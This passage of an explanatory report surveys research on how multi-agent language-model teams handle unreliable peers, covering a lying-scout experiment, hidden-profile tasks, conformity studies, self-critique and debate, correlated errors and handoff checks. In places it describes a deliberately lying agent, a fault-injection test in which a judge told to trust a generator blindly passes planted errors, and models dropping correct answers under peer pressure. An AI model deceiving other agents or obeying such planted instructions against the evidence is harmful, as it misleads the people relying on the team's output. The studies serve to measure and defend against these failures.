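If trusting every agent gave an accuracy of 0.60 and learning which agents lie gave 0.90, a model with an accuracy of 0.84 would have closed 80% of the gap. Newer Claude models closed more of this gap in every scenario. On the routing task, guessing between the two roads would give an accuracy of 0.5. As the bad scout lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models, a smaller line of Claude models, fell to 0.62.

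This score penalises excessive suspicion to some extent, which a count of detected lies does not, because a listener that dismisses an honest scout loses information and chooses worse roads. But the liar is easier to catch than many real sources of error, because it contradicts other scouts on facts they can also see. In the bus report, the analyst hears from only one researcher, so there is no second report to contradict the wrong unit.

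### Decisive facts that only one agent knows

In the second experiment, every agent is honest but each knows something the others don't. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Suppose four agents must recommend bus supplier A or B. All four know the same three facts in favour of A, and each also knows one fact in favour of B that the others don't. Every agent therefore starts with three facts for A and one for B. If they pool everything and the facts count equally, B wins four to three.

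*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes how to build such tasks for language models. A single agent with all the facts must be able to solve the task, and agents must rarely choose correctly before they talk. When both conditions hold, a group that succeeds must have shared its information.

Anthropic had groups of four Claude agents make choices of this kind about hiring, investment and buying property. The agents in each group discussed the options, then each voted. In groups running on Mythos 5, a majority voted for the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes. In groups running on the other models, a majority did so in only 17–36% of episodes, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

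Most of these groups did no better than chance. Four agents tossing coins would give the better option a majority, meaning at least three votes, 5/16 of the time, or about 31%. The models at the bottom of the range did worse than that because the shared facts misled them.

Human groups have similar trouble. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis found that groups spent much more time on information every member had than on information only one member had. These groups were also less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

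A group can fail here either because an agent never mentions its private fact or because the other agents give that fact too little weight. Anthropic doesn't report how often each happened. A developer would want to know, because asking every agent to list what only it knows could fix the first problem but might do little for the second.

### Why a single level of trust fails

Agents in the routing task should ignore the report that disagrees with the others, but in the hidden-profile task, a fact that only one agent reports may be the one that should decide the answer. Anthropic argues that making agents more or less trusting in general will therefore fix one failure and worsen the other.

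A little probability makes the argument more precise. Suppose a source says that a claim is true, and *r* is the chance that this source reports such claims correctly, whether they are true or false. The listener should update its odds as follows:

odds after the report = odds before × r / (1 − r)

Suppose the other evidence is four to one against the claim, and let *r* be the listener's estimate of the probability that a source is right. If *r* is 0.7, the source's report raises the odds for the claim from 0.25 to about 0.58, so the listener still rejects it. If *r* is 0.9, the odds rise to 2.25 and the listener accepts it. A listener that uses the same *r* for every source will therefore either believe both the lying scout and the agent with the decisive fact, at 0.9, or reject both, at 0.7. It needs a separate *r* for each source, based on that source's record or on evidence for what it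 says.

The conflict applies to changes that affect every source equally. A model can still do well at both tasks, as Mythos 5 did. The lying scout contradicts other reports about the same road, whereas a private fact usually concerns something that no other agent has seen. A listener that doubts contradicted reports and accepts uncontradicted ones would therefore do fairly well on both tasks, but a liar could get around this rule by lying only about things that no other agent could see.

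Both experiments cover only Claude models, so they don't show how teams that use other developers' models, or a mix, would behave. In a larger study, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested the trade-off on 23 open-weight models. They first had each model answer questions alone, then told it that several peer models agreed on a different answer. They measured how often a model kept its correct answer when the peers were wrong (resistance) and how often it switched from a wrong answer to the peers' answer when the peers were right (receptivity).

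When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 22.8% of their right answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for single facts from memory. One wrong peer overturned 11.2% on MMLU. However, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten peers were often no more persuasive than five, and that models conformed mainly to answers close to their own.

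Hussain and Nielbo tried six ways to make models less conformist. Here are the average effects of five of them on MMLU, in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | Resistance to wrong peers | Receptivity to right peers |
|---|---|---|
| One peer breaks with the majority but is also wrong | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| The model has a confident, independent persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| The model reflects on its answer | +7.9 | −15.3 |
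| The model changes its answer only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| The model works through the question before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

Reflection raised resistance the most, but it lowered receptivity by nearly twice as much. In disagreements where either the model or its peers are right, reflection raises accuracy when 7.9*w* is greater than 15.3(1 − *w*), where *w* is the share in which the model is right. For reflection to help, the model therefore has to be right in more than about 66% of these disagreements. Reflection would make an agent less accurate if its peers were right more often than it was.

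Some trade-off between resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones was almost inevitable in this experiment. The peers' claims were scripted and came with no record of past accuracy, so rewording the prompt couldn't help the model tell right peers from wrong ones. Working through the question could help, but only when the model was able to reach the answer by itself. On subjects such as mathematics and physics, doing so raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On subjects that depend on recall, neither changed significantly. Hussain and Nielbo grouped the subjects this way after seeing the overall pattern, so the result needs confirmation on new questions.

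Unlike this experiment, the scout task gives the listener a history from which to judge each source separately. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes a related remedy that uses probes to estimate each agent's confidence and gives more weight to messages from agents that seem more credible. This also allows different levels of trust for different agents, but it would give extra weight to a researcher that was confidently wrong about the unit.

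### Do stronger models conform more?

In a May 2026 position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues argue that an early mistake is harder to overturn when a more capable model makes it. They say such a model gives more coherent and persuasive reasons for its decision, which later agents treat as strong evidence.

The evidence comes from 5,760 invented loan applications. Four agents considered each application in turn, acting as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each agent received the earlier agents' decisions and reasons, and all four ran on the same model. With Llama 3.2 3B, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1% of errors.

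Copies of one model often make the same choice independently, so near-total agreement doesn't by itself show that the agents deferred to one another. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave a code branch the same name. Bajaj and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents couldn't see each other's decisions, but they don't report how often those agents agreed. That figure would show how much of the 99.9% comes from deference.

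Their test of different speaking orders is better evidence, and it clearly shows that the first speakers influenced the rest. Given the same applications and instructions each time, Llama 3.1 70B agents approved between 71.5% and 93.2% of the loans, depending on the order in which they spoke. Since the agents nearly always agreed, the whole chain must have approved roughly a fifth or more of the applications in one order and rejected them in another.

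But the same test counts against the claim that scale makes the problem worse. Although the larger models were more unanimous in any given order, the order affected their decisions less. The approval rate varied across orders by about 21 percentage points with the two large models, compared with 59 points with the 3B model. Bajaj and colleagues nevertheless write that sensitivity to order doesn't shrink with scale.

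Their data also show that doubt can grow as it passes along a chain of agents. When one agent called a risk "slightly elevated but acceptable", risk managers later in the chain treated the phrase as a warning, and rejections rose by 23% compared with neutral wording of the same data.

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 kinds of fault in three multi-agent systems. One system, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables. A generator proposes an answer and a judge evaluates it. If the judge finds an error, other agents criticise and revise the answer. To test a fault called blind trust, the researchers changed the judge's standing instructions to make it trust the generator unconditionally, then put errors into the generator's reasoning.

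Robustness here is the share of tasks the system could normally solve that it still solved with the fault in place. It was 6.3% with GPT-5 in all the roles and 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model. Based on the systems' normal success rates on 400 tasks, that is about 22 of 348 tasks for GPT-5 and 221 of 313 for DeepSeek-V3.

Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to obedience. GPT-5 followed the instruction and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often challenged suspicious answers anyway. GPT-5 had been instructed not to look for errors, so the result doesn't mean it was worse at spotting them. In MetaGPT, another of the systems, the experimenters planted false information without an instruction to trust it, and GPT-5's robustness was 45.3%, compared with 23.3% for DeepSeek-V3.

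The blind-trust gap also appeared in only one system. In MetaGPT and the third system, Camel, the same fault reduced robustness to zero with both models. The experiment compared only two models, from different developers, so it can't separate the effect of capability from other differences in training. Ignoring the instruction helped DeepSeek-V3 because the instruction was bad. If the generator had already checked its figures against the source, a judge that ignored an instruction to accept them might reject good work.

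So these studies measure different things.

| Study | Pressure on the agent | Result for stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Bajaj and colleagues | Decisions and reasons from earlier agents | More agreement, but less effect of speaking order |
| Jia and colleagues, blind trust | A standing order to trust another agent | Much less robust in one system |
| Jia and colleagues, false information | A planted falsehood with no order to trust it | More robust in MetaGPT |
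| Anthropic, lying scout | Reports that contradict one another | Better decisions |
| Anthropic, hidden profile | Shared facts that favour the wrong option | Better decisions, with a large jump for Mythos 5 |
| Hussain and Nielbo | Unanimous wrong answers from peers | More accurate models resisted more, but size made no difference |

The results suggest that stronger models are better at using any evidence they have against another agent, and also more likely to obey an instruction not to use it. It also helps to separate accuracy from size, as Hussain and Nielbo do. On MMLU, conformity fell as a model's accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.64) but was unrelated to its number of active parameters (0.01), the only measure of capability that Bajaj and colleagues varied within a model family.

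This account probably doesn't extend to questions of social judgment. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) simulated populations of agents in social and workplace situations. DeepSeek V4 Pro conformed 79% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 92%, while the much weaker GPT-4o mini conformed only 64% of the time. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models also conformed more to a wrong majority when it was labeled as having a safety credential.

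The blind-trust result is mainly a warning about instructions. A developer might add a line such as "the researcher's figures are final" to stop the analyst from reopening settled questions, but that line could do more damage with a model that follows instructions closely. Jia and colleagues recommend letting agents pause or report a problem when an instruction conflicts with the evidence.

### Training against peer pressure

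Prompts did little to help Hussain and Nielbo's models choose between right and wrong peers. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, tested whether training could help more. Their benchmark, KAIROS, simulates a quiz contest. The model sees how its peers answered earlier questions, then sees their answers to a new one before giving its own. Some peers support the answer the model gave alone. Others oppose it, either with the most plausible wrong alternative or with an answer that should be easier to judge, which is the correct one if the model was wrong.

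The experimenters compared three approaches on five Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters:

- Prompting told the model to be confident and judge its peers critically, or had it reflect on its first answer and revise it.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on examples of the quiz with the correct answers supplied.
- Reinforcement learning let the model produce its own reasoning and rewarded it for reaching the correct answer. The method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones.

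The training questions came from different collections than the test questions, so any skill the models learned had to transfer to new material.

Reinforcement learning produced the most accurate models. The best setup, which included peers' answers in training and rewarded only the final answer, averaged 65.6% accuracy without peers and 60.7% with them. Accuracy with peers was 52.4% for the confident prompt, 48.2% for reflection and 44.2% for supervised fine-tuning.

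Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught the models to copy their peers. Llama 3B corrected 94.5% of its wrong answers when its peers gave the right one, up from 44.1% before fine-tuning. Qwen 7B kept 100% of its right answers when its peers supported them, up from 81.0%. A model could achieve both results by repeating what its peers said. When the peers pushed a plausible wrong answer, the fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than they had before fine-tuning. Averaged over all conditions, fine-tuning lowered the share of right answers the models kept by about 16 percentage points and raised the share of wrong answers they corrected by about 7 points.

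The prompts didn't transfer reliably between models. Reflection reduced the loss of accuracy under peer pressure for Qwen2.5 7B but increased it for the Llama models, by up to 20% on the study's robustness measure. That measure is the relative change in accuracy when peers are present:

robustness = (accuracy with peers − accuracy alone) / accuracy alone

This gives −7.5% for the best reinforcement-learning set-up. Song and colleagues are inconsistent about whether that is an improvement. They write in their introduction that reinforcement learning maintained robustness, but in their abstract that it left models less robust than before training. In the detailed results, models that saw peers' answers during training kept about the same robustness on average, though the smallest lost about 4% and the larger ones gained about 4%. Models that trained without peers lost robustness even when their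 accuracy rose.

Reinforcement learning therefore improved the models' accuracy more clearly than their resistance to wrong peers. After training, they kept almost the same share of their right answers as before, within one percentage point. They improved slightly in some of the hardest cases. For example, Qwen 14B kept 57.7% of its right answers, up from 54.0%, when peers that had always agreed with it before gave plausible wrong answers.

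Those histories of agreement also limit what the benchmark can show about choosing whom to believe. KAIROS sets a peer's trust level by how often it agreed with the model in earlier rounds, not by how often it was right. The untrained Qwen 14B relied on this record, so as the trust level rose from 0% to 100%, the share of right answers it kept when faced with plausible wrong ones fell from 67.5% to 54.0%. But a peer that always agrees with the model also shares its mistakes. To learn the skill the scout task requires, a model would need training in which a peer's record showed how accurate that peer had been.

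## Self-critique and debate without new evidence

A team can also try to catch errors without gathering new outside evidence, such as a source page or a test result. One agent can criticise and revise its own draft, or several agents can compare answers and revise them together. Both methods need extra model calls.

### Three loops

Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine in 2023. One model writes a draft, criticises it, and rewrites it to address the criticism. The model repeats the last two steps until it finds nothing to change or reaches a set limit.

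Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues published the same year, suits tasks that an agent can attempt more than once. The agent tries the task, learns whether it succeeded, writes a short lesson about what went wrong, and tries again with the lesson in its context. The loop includes an outside check if a program's tests determine whether the attempt succeeded, but not if the model judges its own attempt.

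In Du and colleagues' version of multi-agent debate, the agents are copies of one model. They exchange and revise answers for a few rounds, and a program can then take the most common answer as the team's.

### Early gains and the 2023 correction

Self-Refine's first results showed large gains on some tasks. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reproduces the original GPT-4 scores, which rose from 25.4 to 74.6 for dialogue replies and from 27.3 to 36.0 for making code faster. Gains on reasoning tasks were smaller. The dialogue scores measured preference, so a reply could improve without the model finding a mistake in it.

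Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often failed to improve their reasoning when they reviewed it without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. In one of their tests, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, but only 183 after one round of review. Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that the review must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, since there were only nine wrong answers to repair.

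When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to make GPT-4 revise only its wrong answers, it corrected four of its nine errors, raising its score to 195. Without the key, it couldn't identify which answers to leave unchanged.

### Answers repaired and answers spoiled

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured both effects in 29 open-weight models, using GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The table below lists the six examples for which Zhang gives full counts, in order of initial accuracy.

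| Model and test | Right at first | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 3.4% | 26.5% | +7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 3.3% | 40.1% | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 |
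| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell because it started with 2,921 right answers, compared with 230 for the smaller one. The same arithmetic limits how many false alarms a checker can raise and still improve accuracy. If a model corrected and spoiled answers at Llama-3.1-8B's rates, revision would lower its accuracy whenever it started above about 65%.

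The 25.5-point gain is probably weak evidence about the effect of self-criticism. A first score of 17.4% is very low for Llama-3.1-8B, which solves most GSM8K problems when it writes out its working, so the second pass may simply have given it room to write that working out. Something similar may have happened with Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K, where about half of its first attempts ran out of space. Zhang also warns that the runs used different set-ups and that some of the records can't be matched item by item.

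The wording of the request also affected the result. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to revise the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Pressing the models harder to change their answers caused more new errors than corrections.

A developer might try having the model revise only its doubtful answers. Zhang trained a small classifier, called a gate, to decide whether to ask for a revision based on signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while with the gate, accuracy did not improve. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't show that every gate was tested on data that wasn't used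 to tune it.

Asking a model which of its own answers need revising is less promising. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged their own answers nine times at each step, and the experimenters tried three rules, allowing a revision if any, most or all of the verdicts were negative. Over repeated rounds, the models usually broke more answers than they fixed, because they couldn't reliably recognise the correct ones.

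The errors that remain in a strong model's work may also be harder to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors after three rounds, while DeepSeek stopped at 20% after one. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper hypothesizes that a model can fix a slip by checking again, but has to rethink the whole problem to fix a wrong set-up.

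Snorkel AI's *The self-critique paradox* (2025) reports a stronger version of the pattern. The company, which sells data for training AI models, ran five rounds of critique on 50 visual tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.1% to 56.9% on the tasks it had found easy and rose from 0% to 60% on those it had always failed, though only three tasks in the second group improved. Sorting tasks by their first score would itself produce some of this pattern, since a score near 100% has little room to rise and a score of 0% can't fall.

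### Debate among newer models

Du and colleagues found that debate improved GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) repeated their procedure with two OpenAI models from 2025, using three agents and three rounds. gpt-4.1's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.7%, and gpt-4.1-mini's started and ended at 93.3%. The test was small, a single run on 100 problems. The figures aren't whole percentages, so they seem to be averages over the three agents' answers, which would make gpt-4.1's drop two answers out of 300.

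Nilayam and colleagues argue that the early gains disappeared because newer models leave few errors on GSM8K to repair. Their results on harder tests support this. On AIME, a mathematics competition, debate added 8.5 points to gpt-4.1's initial score of 36.7%. Most of that gain came from the first exchange of answers, when an agent can see that the other two agree and adopt their answer. A simple vote on the first answers might have produced much of the same gain, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

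Providers differed mainly in how often their models changed an answer. On hard problems from MATH, another mathematics test, gpt-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash started at similar accuracy (76% and 79%), but gpt-4.1 changed 9.2% of its answers between rounds and Gemini changed 1.3%. Nilayam and colleagues found that gpt-4.1 also changed more answers than Gemini when a single agent reviewed its own work. They conclude that each model has its own threshold for treating existing text as settled, probably set by training. This threshold describes the difference more than it explains it, and they leave the cause open. Gemini also ran with its extended reasoning switched off.

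After debate, Gemini's score rose by 1.8 points on the MATH problems and 5.4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while gpt-4.1 lost a point on MATH and stayed level on GPQA. Only 54 of Gemini's changes on GPQA ended in a right answer, out of roughly 1,780 answers per round, which could add 3 points at most. The rest of its GPQA gain probably comes from answers that the scoring program couldn't read in the first round, so this comparison is weak evidence that stubborn models debate better.

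Accuracy can rise even when most changes end in a wrong answer, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. On AIME, 84% of gpt-4.1's changes ended in a wrong answer, and its accuracy still rose. The paper reports that between 53% and 94% of all changes end in a wrong answer, but its main conclusion, that more agents or rounds can't be expected to help, doesn't follow from this.

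The paper's figure for how many changes turned a right answer into a wrong one, under 2%, can't be correct. When gpt-4.1 reviewed its own GPQA answers, it changed 21.7% of them. About a third of the changes ended in a right answer, which alone would have raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points instead, so gpt-4.1 must have changed right answers to wrong ones on about 9.4% of the questions, or in more than two in five of its changes.

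### Ten copies of a small model

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested debate in larger teams of weaker models. Each team had ten copies of one open model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The copies answered, revised their answers twice and then voted.

In the debate condition, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of its nine peers before revising. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. A third condition gave agents their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, to separate the effect of the peers' content from that of a longer prompt. The problems came from GSM-Hard (a version of GSM8K with large, unusual numbers) and five difficult subjects in MMLU. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and every other row in the table used 100 questions.

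| Test and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction | Tokens per problem: debate / self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 / 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 / 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 / 5,335 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 / 6,170 |
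| MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 / 12,831 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 / 7,009 |

Debate never beat self-correction and used two to three times as many tokens. Nearly all of the extra tokens went to reading peers' work. For Llama, the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Qwen did better on GSM-Hard after reading solutions to other problems than after reading its peers' solutions to the problem it was solving. When Ministral's agents had a right answer on GSM-Hard, they abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' work.

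The table is weaker evidence for self-correction than it looks, because the self-correcting agents also voted, while the baseline was one agent answering once. The improvement therefore combines the effects of ten votes and two revisions. A vote on the ten first answers would have separated these effects. Answers were also kept short (350 tokens on GSM-Hard), and a single agent allowed ten times as many tokens matched or beat the debating team with a fraction of the compute.

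Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute part of the damage to the vote, because Qwen's agents corrected wrong answers on the MMLU questions at a higher rate (18.9%) than they spoiled right ones (12.9%). But about 60% of the answers were right to begin with, so for every 100 answers, the agents corrected about eight and spoiled about eight. The exchange therefore produced almost no net gain for the vote to lose.

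Generating new answers may be a better use of the same computing power than revising old ones. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly refined its solutions, while a majority vote over independent solutions became more accurate as the number of solutions grew. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) combines the two methods by taking a vote over many revised answers, and notes that the vote does not necessarily become less accurate even when revision makes answers slightly worse on average.

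A model can improve a great deal by reading a stronger model's work. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2's worked solutions to Mistral on 500 arithmetic problems, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. When Llama was given Mistral's solutions, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral's improved score was only 1.4 points above Llama's score alone, so a developer who knew which model was stronger could have just used Llama.

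### Readers with the same blind spots

A second agent is useful only if it tends to make mistakes on different items from the first. Suppose an agent labels the fuel column in 100 tables as litres or gallons and gets 90 right. A second agent labels the same tables and also gets 90 right, and a person checks the source page whenever the two disagree.

| How often the second agent repeats the first one's errors | Tables on which they agree | Disagreements to look up | Errors left at the end |
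|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 82 | 18 | 1 |
| 50% | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| 100% (same blind spots) | 100 | 0 | 10 |

A second reader that is 90% accurate removes nine out of ten errors if its mistakes are independent of the first reader's, but none if it makes the same mistakes. Perfect agreement is the worst case here, though someone who saw only the two sets of labels would probably find it the most reassuring.

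Different models' errors are partly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this similarity, because good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong.

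Voting works less well when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, turns the idea into a theorem. The preprint is not peer-reviewed and reports no experiments, so it is best read as an argument about what follows from certain assumptions. Let *G* be a draft, *T* whether it is right, *S* the score a reviewer gives it, and *Z* the blind spots that writer and reviewer share. Assume that, for someone who already knows *G* and *Z*, the score adds nothing about whether the draft is right. Then

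I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

*I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The score can therefore provide no more information about the draft than the shared blind spots do. Under a similar assumption, the same limit applies to any number of repeated reviews, so ten approvals may be little more informative than one.

The argument depends almost entirely on its assumption, which fails if the reviewer can independently test the draft against the question, as Brilliant acknowledges. The theorem's ceiling may also be high enough to allow very informative self-review. Brilliant proposes measuring how often a reviewer accepts wrong drafts, which a developer can do without the theorem.

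Some failures of self-review depend on whose text the error appears in, rather than on missing knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text. Fourteen non-reasoning models showed an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, a measure of their failure to correct errors in their own text that they could correct in the user's. This is a reason to show a draft to a fresh copy of the model as someone else's work, which Brilliant also suggests, though only as a rule of thumb.

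Adding "Wait" after the model's own text reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, but it may also make the model object to correct work, as "Wait a minute" did in *Pushback in a Haystack*.

### Training a model to correct itself

Prompts mostly change how often a model revises, but training can also teach it when to revise. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), the trained models revised less often and were more accurate than models that used other correction methods. They revised mainly on harder problems, where the first attempt was likely to be wrong. Some of the other methods produced many revisions and lower scores.

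Models are usually trained to correct themselves through reinforcement learning over two attempts, with a reward that depends on the results. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) surveys this work and credits reinforcement learning, rather than training on worked examples, with making self-correction usable. That fits the experiments on peer pressure, in which models trained on examples seemed to learn to copy their peers. But the two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models in Zhang's table learned from a larger model's written reasoning, without reinforcement learning of their own, and they changed only 3–4% of their right answers to wrong ones while correcting 40–48% of their wrong answers. Training on examples may work well enough if the examples contain real corrections.

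A higher final score after such training doesn't prove that a model has become better at correcting itself, because its first drafts may have improved. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart and then to improve the code after feedback. In one stage, the model learned from several different revisions of the same first draft, so the training specifically rewarded good revisions. In another, it learned from the first draft and the revision together, and its first drafts improved as well. A developer has to compare the answers before and after revision to tell whether the revision helped.

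Training may help more when a model does receive outside feedback. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 kept improving their programs from round to round, while non-reasoning models soon stopped improving. Logic errors remained hard for all of them to fix.

### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

Problems such as SAT puzzles are the best case for self-correction. A SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the solver has to set every letter to true or false so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution can mean searching through a huge number of combinations, but a model can check a proposed solution just by reading down the list, without any outside information.

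*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT puzzles and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. The rates below come from the paper's published counts.

| Model | SAT: right answers spoiled | SAT: wrong answers repaired | HLE: right answers spoiled | HLE: wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
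| Mistral Large | 6% | 50% | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 74% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | under 1% | 68% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | under 1% | 58% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for SAT, 2.5 for HLE) | 0% | 100% | 27% | 16% |

On SAT, the models kept nearly all their right answers and corrected at least half of their wrong ones. On HLE, most of them abandoned more than half of their right answers, and they corrected wrong ones about as often as guessing at random among five to ten options would. Their HLE scores still rose slightly because they had few right answers to begin with.

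The same contrast appeared within BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Self-correction helped more on tasks whose answers were easier to check, as rated by language-model judges (a correlation of 0.65). Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single first answer, so their results don't show whether it beats several fresh attempts with the same amount of compute. For SAT, a short program could also check the answer perfectly.

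Repeated checking can help even when the individual checks are poor. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, a workshop paper from August 2026, Watts and Sokol have several copies of a model vote on each answer, and a new one is generated if too few approve. They chose a mathematics problem that GPT-4o mini normally solved but got wrong 62% of the time when a user insisted on a false answer. A single checker approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six checkers, only 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost. Watts and Sokol say they required four approvals, but their formula gives their predicted results only with three.

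The checkers were given the problem and the final answer but not the user's insistence, which had misled the first model. Leaving it out may have helped as much as the voting did.

Watts and Sokol calculate that enough checkers could cut failures to one in a trillion, but they tested nothing close to that rate. Their proof holds only if at least one good answer wins more approval than every bad one. If the checkers prefer a particular wrong answer, adding checkers and raising the threshold makes that answer more likely to get through. For example, checkers without the source page might well prefer a fuel report that treats gallons as litres throughout over a correct one with an awkward note about conversion.

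## Checks built into the workflow: questions, votes, tests and rollback

The checkers in Watts and Sokol's experiment could vote on an answer but couldn't look anything up. Developers can also change the workflow so that agents ask about missing details, vote on one small step at a time, go back when something goes wrong, or run tests. The gates between the financial agents were one such change.

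### Questions at the handoff

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between agents and can ask a question before the work continues. To find out what goes wrong at handoffs, they had annotators label the messages in 824 logs of multi-agent runs, and the labels fell into four kinds of error. The examples below are invented, and the last column comes from later tests of AgentAsk.

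| Kind of error | Example from the bus report | Share of errors in the logs | Settled with one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | The fuel column has no unit | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Signal corruption | A column labelled "litres" contains gallons | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| Referential drift | "The old buses" means different buses to two agents | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| Capability gap | The writer has to redo a calculation | 6.8% | 49.5% |

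For each message, AgentAsk decides whether to ask, which agent to ask and how to word the question. Lin and colleagues first had a larger model label failed runs with the questions it would have asked, then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate it. They next used reinforcement learning, because imitation doesn't teach a model when to stay silent. AgentAsk gained a point when a question needed no follow-up and lost one when it did. It also lost points for asking repeatedly and gained points for correct formatting and a correct final answer.

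Rewarding individual questions made a large difference. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, one team of agents scored 79.0% without AgentAsk and 83.6% with it. When Lin and colleagues trained AgentAsk only on whether the final answer was right, the team scored 79.7%. A single result at the end of a run probably gives a model too little information to learn which of its questions helped.

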